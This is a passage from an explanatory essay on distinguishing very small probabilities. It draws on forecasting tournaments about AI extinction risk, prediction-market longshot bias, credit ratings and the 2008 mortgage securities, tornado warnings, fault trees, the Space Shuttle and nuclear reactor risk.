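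This record is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. It is a much weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction, which also depends on whether very capable AI would kill everyone. When the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that human-level AI arrived by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, to 1%. So even if superforecasters were completely wrong about timing, correcting that mistake would close only part of the gap.

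The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate participants, who might also have had better judgement about extinction, didn't lean toward either side.

Waiting until 2100 won't help much either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then, and the experts gave it a 97% chance. If humanity survives, the odds that the superforecasters were right rather than the experts will rise by a factor of only 1.03. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be alive to use the evidence, which will favour the experts by about 8 to 1.

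### Averaging estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But when estimates of a small risk differ widely, the choice of averaging method can affect the combined estimate more than the forecasters' knowledge does.

Suppose the government with a million lives at stake asks five experts how likely the hazard is to strike. They answer 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is the sum of these numbers divided by five. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back.

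| Method | Combined estimate | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | About 2% | 20,000 |
| Geometric mean | About 1 in 6,300 | 160 |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The arithmetic mean is almost 130 times the geometric mean. Improving roads and hospitals instead would save 1,000 lives, so the government should remove the hazard only if it uses the arithmetic mean rather than either of the others.

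The expert who said 1 in 10 accounts for 99% of the arithmetic mean. If that expert had said 1% instead, the mean would fall from 2% to 0.2%, but it would hardly change if the other four all said zero. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the expert with the lowest estimate had said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, the geometric mean would fall to 1 in 25,000, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. In practice, some forecasters do answer zero, as in seven of the 163 forecasts of extinction from AI. Without those seven, the arithmetic mean of the annual risks is about 22 times the geometric mean.

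The right average depends on why the experts disagree. If each relies on a different theory, and if one of those theories is correct but the government has no idea which, the probability of disaster is the arithmetic mean. The one-in-five chance that the risk is 1 in 10 contributes 2 percentage points by itself. If the experts are instead making noisy estimates of the same quantity, as Dana did with fire risks, the geometric mean is better because it tends to cancel out such errors.

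Even in that case, the government shouldn't treat 1 in 6,300 as the risk. Because there are only five estimates and they are so far apart, the standard error of their geometric mean is a factor of about seven in each direction. The higher possible risks raise the expected number of deaths more than the lower ones reduce it, so the expected number is above 160. Before doing any of this arithmetic, the government should ask the expert who said 1 in 10 to explain why, because the decision may depend on that one answer.

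The Good Judgment Project won IARPA's tournament with a method that, according to Friedman and colleagues, gave more weight to people with better records and then "extremized" the combined forecast, moving it away from 50%. This makes sense when each forecaster has only part of the evidence, because the group knows more than any member. Suppose the adjustment multiplies the log odds by 1.5. It would then turn 70% into 78%, and 1 in 6,300 into about 1 in 500,000. A few hundred ordinary questions could test the first change but not the second.

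### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

In 2022 Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who studies extreme risks, and two co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" when applied to extreme events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, replied with two colleagues, and Taleb answered them.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, object that tournaments score people on yes-or-no questions, whereas the damage from a war or pandemic has no fixed size. Let *P*(*K*) be the probability that a disaster kills more than *K* people. The expected number of deaths from disasters above that size is

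*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upward.

The first term is the usual death toll multiplied by its probability. The integral adds the deaths beyond *K*. It can be much larger than the first term when the distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. In a common model of such tails, *P*(*x*) is proportional to *x* to the power −α, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for pandemics and wars.

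The difference could reverse the government's decision. Suppose its hazard would kill at least a million people instead of exactly a million, α is 0.5, and the death toll can't exceed the world population of about 8 billion.

| Probability that the hazard strikes | Expected deaths if it kills exactly a million | Expected deaths with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 18,000 |

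With the fat tail, the probability above which removing the hazard is better than saving 1,000 lives falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 178,000. Removing the hazard is then better whether the risk is 1% or 1 in 10,000, so a government that carefully established which figure was right but ignored the size of the worst cases would have worked on the wrong problem.

Taleb and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that skill at predicting *P*(*K*) provides no information about the expected damage. In the table, a risk 100 times higher still means 100 times as many expected deaths. They are right that a forecaster also needs to know the shape of the tail, and that some changes can make disasters rarer but worse. Their objection is weakest for human extinction, where the number of deaths is fixed by definition. The problem there is the lack of evidence that anyone's probabilities are accurate.

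The two sides disagree less on this point than the tone of their papers suggests. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say that their programme never aimed to estimate the risk of extreme events. They accept that there are good statistical reasons to expect its methods to become less effective as events become rarer. They also accept that nobody had tested whether superforecasting teams could handle extreme risks, but add that their critics don't know where the methods stop working either.

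Tetlock and colleagues mainly counter that precaution also depends on judging probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors want strong precautions only against a certain class of systemic risks, and accept that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can identify the frivolous claims without deciding that some catastrophes are too improbable to worry about. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth.

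This is a strong argument that governments need such judgements, but it doesn't show that superforecasters can supply them. Tetlock and colleagues give a rough illustration of skill on ordinary tournament questions. If superforecasters set their alarm threshold to catch half of the events that happen, they also raise false alarms for 16% of those that don't. Regular forecasters raise false alarms for 31%.

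If this skill carried over in full to rare disasters, a superforecaster would be about three times as likely to raise an alarm before a disaster as when none followed. An alarm would therefore raise the estimate of a 1-in-10,000 risk to about 1 in 3,200. Raising it to 1% would take evidence about 30 times stronger than the alarm. If a government asked superforecasters to screen 10,000 hazards, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of striking, it would receive about 1,600 false alarms. On average, one hazard would strike, and the government would have a roughly even chance of being warned about it.

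## Do prediction markets price unlikely events correctly?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a dam failing this year costs 5 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 8% expects to receive 8 cents on average, so she has a reason to buy, while a trader who thinks it is 2% has a reason to sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two sides balance. People usually read a price of 5 cents as a probability of 5%.

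A market price might be more accurate than an average of forecasts because traders have money at stake. Confident people can bet more, people who are often wrong run out of money, and anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. According to *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of the American exchange Kalshi, an early market at the University of Iowa predicted vote shares in the 1988 US presidential election better than opinion polls did.

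But a price need not equal traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders bet their whole budget on the side they prefer. If their budgets are equal, a price of 1 cent means that 1% of them are buying, because one buyer can afford as many contracts at 1 cent as 99 sellers can back at 99 cents each. If the buyers think the chance is just above 1% and everyone else thinks it is zero, the average belief is about 1 in 10,000. If the buyers are certain the event will happen and everyone else thinks the chance is just below 1%, the average is about 2%.

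In other models, the price equals the average belief if traders limit their bets in a particular way and their beliefs are spread evenly around the average. Beliefs about a 1-in-10,000 risk are unlikely to be spread evenly, because they can't go below zero.

### The favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi

Researchers have known since at least 1949 that bets on unlikely winners ("longshots") tend to return less than bets on likely ones ("favourites"). Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias.

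Bürgi and colleagues looked for it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They took the last price before each market closed and, where they could, prices from the ten days before. Someone who buys "yes" at 5 cents is trading with someone who buys "no" at 95 cents, so they counted both prices. This gave them 313,972 prices, about a third of which were 10 cents or less.

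In general, the higher the price, the more often the event happened, and prices became more accurate as closing time approached. But buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. A small error is enough to produce a large loss on a cheap contract. If 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, the price is wrong by only two percentage points, but buyers lose 40% of their money.

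A loss of 60% suggests these contracts won about 40% as often as their prices implied. That is a serious error for an investor, but small compared with the factor of 100 between a 1% risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk.

The study can't show whether traders would price a 1-in-10,000 risk correctly, because Kalshi allowed only whole-cent prices from 1 to 99. The right price would be a hundredth of a cent, so the 1-cent minimum, which is correct for a 1% risk, is 100 times too high. Anyone who bought at that price would lose 99% of their money in the long run, even if every trader knew the true risk. A 1-cent price therefore covers every risk from about 1% down to zero, like the bottom band of an official word scale. Even the 1-in-1,000 dividing line for the government with a million lives at stake would be a tenth of a cent, which is below the minimum.

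Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the pricing errors across the whole range of prices. At 1 cent, the line implies that contracts win −0.7% of the time, which is impossible, so the overall trend doesn't show how accurate the lowest prices are.

### Why the unit of counting changes the result on Polymarket

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket, an exchange that records its trades on a blockchain. They compared the price of each purchase with what the contract eventually paid, leaving out fees.

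Polymarket groups related markets into "events". For example, the 2024 presidential election was one event, with a separate market for each candidate. The average return on purchases below 10 cents depended on whether the researchers pooled all the money, weighted each market equally or weighted each event equally.

| Method | Average return | 95% interval | How often contracts won, minus their price |
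|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all the money | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 percentage points |
| Count each market equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 percentage points |
| Count each event equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 percentage points |

The same purchases can show a gain or a loss, depending on how returns are averaged. Suppose one event has a single market, in which buyers of longshots gain 50%, and another has nine markets, in each of which they lose 20%. The average return is −13% across the ten markets but +15% across the two events. If buyers spend $50 on the first event and $950 on the second, they lose 16.5% of their money overall.

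Something similar happened on Polymarket. Longshots did worst in events with 26 or more markets, where buyers lost 34% in the average market. Only 1,836 events were this large, but they contained 86,161 markets, so giving every event equal weight reduced their influence and raised the average return by about 10 percentage points. Weighting the events by the money spent on longshots then lowered the average by 23 points, because people had spent more in events where longshots did badly.

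In the middle row of the table, buyers lost money even though contracts won slightly more often than their prices implied. This can happen because the same error has a larger effect on the percentage return at a lower price. If a 1-cent contract never wins, the error is −1 percentage point and the return is −100%. If an 8-cent contract wins 10% of the time, the error is +2 points and the return is +25%. Across these two contracts, the average error is +0.5 points, but the average return is −37.5%.

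The pooled result is useful for working out who lost money. To judge whether a particular contract's price can be trusted, it is better to use how often contracts won, counting each market equally. By that measure, longshots were slightly underpriced. The pooled loss is uncertain because its interval includes zero. The data included about 100 million purchases below 10 cents, but many of them depended on the same outcomes.

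The bias also varied by subject. Bets on longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency, whether the researchers pooled the money or counted each market equally. In sports, these bets made money on average by both methods, though neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Results near 1 cent

An average error of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters for a 1% risk, but it is 20 times as large as a 1-in-10,000 risk. A market with that average error could still price every 1-in-10,000 event at 0.21 cents for a contract that pays $1, which is 21 times the correct price.

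The contracts that people bought below 10 cents on Polymarket cost 1.17 cents on average, and about 0.94% of them won. That win rate could mean that every contract had about a 1% chance, or that a few had a much better chance and the rest had almost none.

When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded purchases at 2 cents or less, the pooled loss grew to 23.8%, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7%. So the evidence of overpricing is clearer between 2 and 10 cents than for all purchases below 10 cents, and the cheapest purchases must have lost less on average than the others.

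They also sorted the low prices into bins one cent wide. From 4 cents upward, contracts in every low-priced bin won less often than their prices implied. Below 4 cents, contracts won more often than implied in some bins and less often in others. The gap in these bins was never larger than 0.53 percentage points, but that is still 53 times a 1-in-10,000 risk. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 1 cent, so it mixes events with a 1-in-10,000 chance and events almost a hundred times as likely.

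Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied both exchanges but left out prices below 5 cents, because tiny price changes there affect the results too much. Le then estimated what the log odds of a price must be multiplied by to match what happened. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month before closing, the multiplier was 1.83. That turns a price of 5 cents into a probability of about 0.5%, ignoring a separate correction for overall bias.

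If the same pattern continued down to 1 cent, the probability would be about 1 in 4,500. For sports contracts two days to a week before closing, the multiplier was 1.04, which turns 1 cent into a little under 1%. A 1-cent price could then be nearly right for a game and 45 times too high for an election. This is only an extrapolation from higher prices, but it shows that we might learn little from a 1-cent price without a track record for that kind of event.

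An event can also be very unlikely when its contract has a higher price. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports markets. Prices were well calibrated for most of each game but not in the last ten minutes. In ice hockey, contracts that cost between 10 and 40 cents during those minutes almost never won.

Traders could try to get around the price floor with a parlay, a single bet that pays only if several events all happen. A parlay can be much less likely to win than a bet on any one of the events. Moshrefi compared the prices of parlays on different games with the product of the individual games' prices. The parlays were overpriced relative to that product, and the gap grew with the number of games. This was true even when the individual prices came from the stage of the game when they were almost perfectly calibrated. For independent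 events, multiplying the individual prices would therefore give a better estimate than the parlay's price.

### Rival explanations for expensive longshots

One explanation is that people overestimate small probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which the average trader's belief lies partway between the true probability and 50%. To match the losses on Kalshi, they moved beliefs about 9% of the way toward 50%. By that formula, the average trader would put a 1% risk at 5.4% and a 1-in-10,000 risk at 4.5%, and so would hardly distinguish them.

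But the formula is too crude to establish this. The researchers fitted the model to price bands about ten cents wide. They also assumed that traders disagree by the same number of percentage points about every event, so when the true risk is 1%, about three in ten traders in the model assign the event a negative probability.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe doubt that misjudgement explains the losses on longshots, partly because the errors on Polymarket were largest at moderate prices. Contracts that cost between 35 and 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied. But measuring errors in percentage points makes those on longshots look small, because a 1-cent contract can't be overpriced by more than one point. As a share of the price, the error at 35 to 40 cents was about 16%, close to the pooled loss on longshots. Their stronger objection is that if people generally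 overestimated small probabilities, the bias should have appeared in sports too.

Another possibility is that people know the odds are poor but enjoy the small chance of a large win, as with a lottery ticket. Some accounts on Polymarket did keep returning to longshots. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy them spent 26.6% of the money that went into low-priced purchases the next month. They lost 22.0% on these purchases, compared with 20.3% for other accounts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take this as evidence against the idea that a distinctive group of longshot lovers sustains the bias. But such people would pay the same market prices as everyone else, so there is little reason to expect them to lose more per dollar.

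Disagreement could also raise the price of a longshot, since the people who buy it are those who think it most likely to win. Bürgi and colleagues tested this by removing the average misjudgement from their model and leaving only the disagreement. The model predicted that "makers", who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it, would earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, but makers actually lost money on them. This suggests that disagreement isn't the whole explanation, though the prediction assumes that people disagree equally about every event.

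Trading costs explain some of the losses. On Kalshi, takers, who accept an existing offer, lost 31.5% on the average contract, compared with 9.6% for makers, who post the offers. Only takers paid a fee, so fees can't explain why makers lost money. On Polymarket, bets on longshots lost 5.2% in markets without fees when each market counted equally.

Traders also pay the spread, the gap between the lowest price a seller will accept and the highest price a buyer will offer. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) found that the typical spread on Polymarket was about 18% of the price for contracts below 10 cents and 4% for contracts near 50 cents, though only 33 of the 600 markets sampled were below 10 cents. Dubach thinks the wide spread reflects the risk of offering to trade longshots rather than mistaken beliefs. In a thesis on prediction markets, Bergring similarly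 attributes the bias to fees and the minimum price step. If the highest bid for a contract is 1 cent and the lowest offer is 2 cents, the spread is two-thirds of the midpoint, so a buyer can lose heavily even if the midpoint is exactly right.

Finally, sellers may stay away because a bet ties up their money until the event is settled. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier research on InTrade, an older market, where longshots were overpriced long before closing but not near it. On Polymarket, the pooled loss on longshots was 10.9% in markets due to close within a day of the purchase and 29.9% in those due to close within 30 days.

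At an interest rate of 4% a year, the 99 cents behind a 1-cent contract would earn about a third of a cent in 30 days but only a hundredth of a cent in one day. Lost interest could therefore explain much of the loss over a month but hardly any over a day. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found larger pooled losses in events where traders could back several contracts with the same dollar, which is the opposite of what the lost-interest explanation predicts. But those events might differ from events without that option in other ways that explain the larger losses.

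### Selling a 1-cent contract on an event a year away

Suppose a contract on a dam failing within a year costs 1 cent, and an insurance assessor knows that the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The contract costs 100 times what it is worth, so she could expect to profit by betting against it. She would pay 99 cents for the "no" side, which pays $1 if the dam survives the year. Her average profit would be 0.99 cents, a return of 1%. If she could lend the money to the government at 4% instead, she would earn almost 4 cents without any risk from the dam.

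Clara should sell only if the "no" side is cheap enough to return at least 4%. The table applies this threshold to the two risks, before fees.

| True risk over the year | Average payout from "no" | Most that Clara should pay for "no" | Lowest price at which she should sell "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 cents | 95.2 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99 cents | 96.1 cents | 3.9 cents |

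With whole-cent prices, Clara would sell for no less than 5 cents if the risk were 1% and no less than 4 cents if it were 1 in 10,000. A hundredfold difference in risk changes her minimum price by one cent. If an enthusiastic buyer pushes the price up to 3 cents, Clara has no reason to push it back down, even if she is sure it is too high.

An exchange could remove this obstacle by paying interest on her stake. At a price of 1 cent, she would then expect to gain about 0.92 cents per contract, after allowing for Kalshi's old fee for takers and the small risk of the dam failing. To make $1,000, she would have to stake about $108,000, but half of the Kalshi contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied attracted less than $9,000 in total from both sides. Her expected profit would also disappear if she thought there was even a 1% chance that the exchange would collapse or settle the contract wrongly.

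Betting against longshots can lose money even over a couple of days. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the highest temperature in ten cities. In data up to May 2026, contracts priced at 10 cents or less two days ahead were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. The researchers then calculated the return from betting against such contracts 30 to 48 hours ahead in July. A trader would have won 97.8% of 11,924 bets but lost 0.13% of the money staked before fees, or 0.23% after them, because the rare losses outweighed the small wins.

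Even a market with tiny price steps, no fees and generous interest wouldn't help estimate the risk of human extinction. Nobody could collect on a contract that paid out when humanity died out, so a trader who thought the risk was 1% would have no more financial reason to buy the contract than one who thought it was 1 in 10,000.

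## Which professions make the distinction, and how?

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely companies are to default, or fail to pay a debt on time. They have rated thousands of companies a year for decades, and many of those companies had far less than a 1% chance of defaulting in the following year. The agencies therefore have a long record of how often very unlikely events happened, which forecasting tournaments and prediction markets lack.

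### Corporate credit ratings

S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers 1981 to 2024. The table shows how often companies in each grade defaulted within a year.

| Grade | Average default rate | As "1 in X" | Highest rate in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | No defaults | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.38% |
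| BBB | 0.14% | 1 in 700 | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 1 in 180 | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 1 in 34 | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 1 in 4 | 49.46% |

Credit analysts can separate groups of companies whose default risks differ by a factor of 100. On the credit rating scale, a 1-in-10,000 risk of default falls between AAA and AA, and a 1% risk falls between BB and B. Companies rated B defaulted more than 100 times as often as companies rated AA.

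A credit analyst studies a company's debts and prospects and gives it a grade, which S&P Global describes as a view of where the company ranks. Statisticians then count how many companies in each grade default. The analyst only has to rank companies by risk, as Boris could do with workshops and offices, and doesn't have to estimate any tiny probabilities. The default counts supply the calibration that Boris lacked.

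S&P Global measures the quality of the ranking with a Gini ratio, which compares it with a perfect ranking. The ratio averages 83% over one year and 72% over five years.

The count is much less informative for the safest companies. No AAA company defaulted within a year, but by the rule of three, it would take 30,000 company-years without a default to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000. S&P Global's figures imply that it was rating about 6,800 companies at the start of 2024. Very few were AAA, and even if all of them had been, reaching 30,000 company-years would take more than four years. The AA average is also fragile, because all the AA defaults came in two of the 44 years, 1999 and 2008.

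BBB companies normally default about seven times as often as AA companies, but in 2008 the rates were 0.49% and 0.38%. The AA rate was 19 times its long-run average and the BBB rate was 3.5 times its average, while the rate for CCC/C companies had hardly changed. The exact AA figure means little, because a couple of failures can produce a rate of 0.38% in a small group. But the 2008 rates suggest that differences in risk between safe grades can shrink in a crisis.

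A grade also doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. Among companies rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009, a 43-fold increase. An investor who used the long-run average of 2.93% as a forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 12 in 2007 and 4 in 2009, even though B companies were riskier than BB companies in both years.

Default rates also rise with the length of the period. Sheridan (2026), writing for an Australian bond dealer, reports S&P's updated five-year rates as 0.41% (about 1 in 240) for companies rated A− and 2.31% for those rated BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The corresponding figures in 2019 were 0.68% and 3.44%, so even long-run averages can change by a third or more in a few years.

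### AAA mortgage securities in 2008

The agencies used the same letters for securities backed by mortgages. To create one, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. If borrowers default, the lowest tranche loses money first and the highest tranche last. The highest tranche can therefore be much safer than the average loan, and it usually received an AAA rating.

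Until the crisis, the ratings' record looked excellent. The Treasurer (2008), a magazine for corporate finance staff, published S&P figures showing that 97.85% of AAA structured securities, the class that includes mortgage securities, were still rated AAA after five years, and only 0.09% had fallen to CCC. McGraw-Hill, then S&P's parent company, reported a five-year default rate up to 2008 of 0.18% for AAA structured securities, slightly lower than the 0.27% for AAA corporate bonds.

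Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that Moody's, another large agency, downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Mortgages or home equity loans backed 64% of all the downgraded securities. A downgrade does not mean that a security defaulted, though some of these securities did much worse than lose a grade.

The worst performers were collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, built from other mortgage securities. A bank bought middling tranches, often rated BBB, from many mortgage pools. It combined them into a new pool, divided that pool into tranches, and obtained AAA ratings for most of the new tranches. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, reports that about 30% of the CDOs of this type issued in 2005 suffered an "event of default", which occurs when the underlying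 assets perform very poorly. For those issued in the second half of 2006, the figure was over 70%. Most of the AAA tranches created directly from mortgages had not defaulted when MacKenzie wrote.

The CDO ratings depended on how likely the underlying securities were to fail together. Suppose each security in a large pool has a 2% chance of defaulting, and the AAA tranche loses money only if more than half default. In the simplest model of the kind the agencies used, each security's financial health depends partly on a shared factor, such as national house prices, and partly on chance events specific to that security. The correlation is the share of the variation in financial health that comes from the shared factor.

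| Correlation | Chance that more than half of the securities default |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero |
| 0.3 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 540 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 92 |

Increasing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the risk from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1%, even though the risk of each security stays the same.

According to MacKenzie, S&P and Moody's assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan. Around 2006, some specialists at one agency estimated the correlation from the mortgages themselves and got about 0.8. They never wrote up the result, because they thought their method was crude and a different group rated the CDOs built from such securities.

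One group in each agency rated the mortgage securities, and another rated the CDOs built from them. The first group gave credit for spreading the loans across the country, which protects a pool against a local fall in house prices. The second group then gave credit for combining many such pools. This counted the same benefit twice, because each pool was already spread across the country and combining them gave little further protection against a national fall.

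The division of labour within the rating agencies seems to have mattered in its own right, apart from the fees that banks paid for ratings. MacKenzie points out that the agencies did examine the underlying assets of CDOs built from other corporate CDOs, where one group handled the whole job, although fees were at stake there too. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if some banks shopped around for the most generous agency, but more than 80% of tranches had ratings from at least two.

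More data might not have helped. In MacKenzie's account, a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious at the time, and one study of losses on American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had found an average of only 0.06. The analysts had thousands of securities to study but hardly any independent examples of a substantial nationwide fall in house prices, because there had not been one since the Great Depression.

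An investor therefore couldn't assume that an AAA mortgage security was as safe as an AAA company. *Credit ratings across asset classes* compared default rates and other measures over a long period and found large, persistent differences between types of security with the same grade. S&P Global reported that the default rate for structured securities fell to a 15-year low in 2022. That is reassuring about ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show how the securities would perform in another national housing crash.

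### Tornado warnings

American weather forecasters get much more practice with rare events, because about 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States each year. Even so, a tornado is very unlikely at any particular place and time. Suppose a typical tornado warning covers 300 square miles for half an hour. If someone divided the mainland United States into areas of that size and the year into half-hours, about 1 in 150,000 of the combinations would contain a tornado.

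The National Weather Service issues a warning when radar or a witness indicates that a tornado is imminent or already on the ground. A tornado has followed roughly 30% of its warnings, and about a third of tornadoes have struck without a warning. These figures vary from year to year, but they imply that a warning raises the probability of a tornado from about 1 in 150,000 to about 30%. Without a warning, the probability is about 1 in 450,000.

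This distinction is far larger than the one between 1% and 1 in 10,000. Forecasters can make it because a rotating storm on radar is extremely strong evidence. They also learn within an hour whether they were right, thousands of times a year, which also helps. A warning doesn't state a probability, but a resident who read it as a 30% chance of a tornado somewhere in the area would be well calibrated.

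Earlier in the day, when forecasters have weaker evidence, the National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center publishes maps of the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of any point. The lowest probability it marks is 2%, which is at least ten times the average for a random day and place, and it leaves areas below that blank. A town with a 1% chance and a town with a 1-in-10,000 chance therefore look the same on the map, as they do on several official word scales.

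### How a fault tree works

Engineers who design dams, spacecraft and nuclear reactors often calculate the risk of a disaster with a fault tree, because they can't wait for enough disasters to measure it directly. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to failures that are common enough to measure. Some researchers now apply this method to AI.

Suppose that a dam will burst if its operators can't open a gate during the spring flood. An engineer could estimate the risk in four steps:

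1. Write the disaster at the top of the tree: "the gate stays shut".
2. List the ways it could happen. Either both of the motors that can open the gate fail, or debris jams the gate.
3. Estimate the probability of each basic failure from tests and maintenance records. Say that each motor fails in 1 spring out of 100, and debris jams the gate in 1 spring out of 100,000.
4. Combine the probabilities. The motors must *both* fail, so the engineer multiplies 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 and gets 1 in 10,000. *Either* route is enough to burst the dam, so the engineer adds the two and gets 11 in 100,000, or about 1 in 9,100.

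A few hundred tests of each motor would support the 1-in-10,000 figure, but only if the motors fail independently. If they are in the same room, one leak could ruin both.

The table shows how the risk of losing both motors changes if some of each motor's failures have a cause that disables both. Each motor still fails in 1 spring out of 100.

| Share of each motor's failures with a shared cause | Chance that both motors fail |
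|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If shared causes account for 10% of each motor's failures, for example, they disable both motors in 1 spring out of 1,000. Each motor also fails for its own reasons in 9 springs out of 1,000, but both do so in the same spring only about 8 times in 100,000. The second motor therefore makes the dam about nine times safer, rather than the intended 100 times.

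Testing the motors one at a time won't reveal this, because each has the same failure rate in every row. Engineers can look for shared causes by inspecting the building, studying accidents elsewhere and testing the motors together under bad conditions. They can also put the motors in separate rooms and buy them from different manufacturers. They may still miss a shared cause, and a fault tree includes no probability for a failure that nobody put in it.

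### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on the shuttle fleet's 25th mission, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report about how NASA judged reliability. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

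The shuttles' flight record was too short to settle the question. Before the Challenger accident, they had completed 24 flights without losing a crew, which is only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the accident with debates about risks from AI, notes that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on.

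People could still make a sensible estimate from comparable cases. Feynman described how a range safety officer had studied almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Many of those failures involved new designs, so 1 in 50 seemed fairer for a mature rocket. Feynman thought special care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. This method ruled out the managers' figure without a detailed model of the shuttle, because no similar rocket had come anywhere near it.

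NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in all and lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is 1 in 68.

| Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0135 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | 1 in 1.1 million |

The engineers' estimate fits the record well, and the managers' estimate doesn't. A figure of 1 in 10,000 would also have been badly wrong.

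Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early missions and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If those figures are right, even the engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of about ten in 1986, and the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was only about 8%. The analysts knew about both accidents, so their calculations are not an independent check, but they show how much a detailed risk model can change once its builders know what to include.

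The shuttle program also had warnings. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before a seal failure destroyed Challenger. Feynman criticized managers for treating the damage as acceptable on the grounds that those flights had survived it. A count of lost shuttles would have left out those flights, but the seal damage was better evidence about the risk than the 24 safe landings were.

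### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers calculate the core-damage frequency, the chance per year that a reactor's fuel will overheat and begin to melt. The first large study of this kind, which American regulators published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Later calculations for American plants mostly fall between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The designers of some of the newest reactors calculate a chance below 1 in a million.

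The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years. Three accidents severely damaged reactor cores, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Fukushima destroyed three cores, so the rate per reactor-year is about 1 in 4,000 counting cores, or about 1 in 6,700 counting accidents. Including the partial meltdowns at some early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, would raise both rates.

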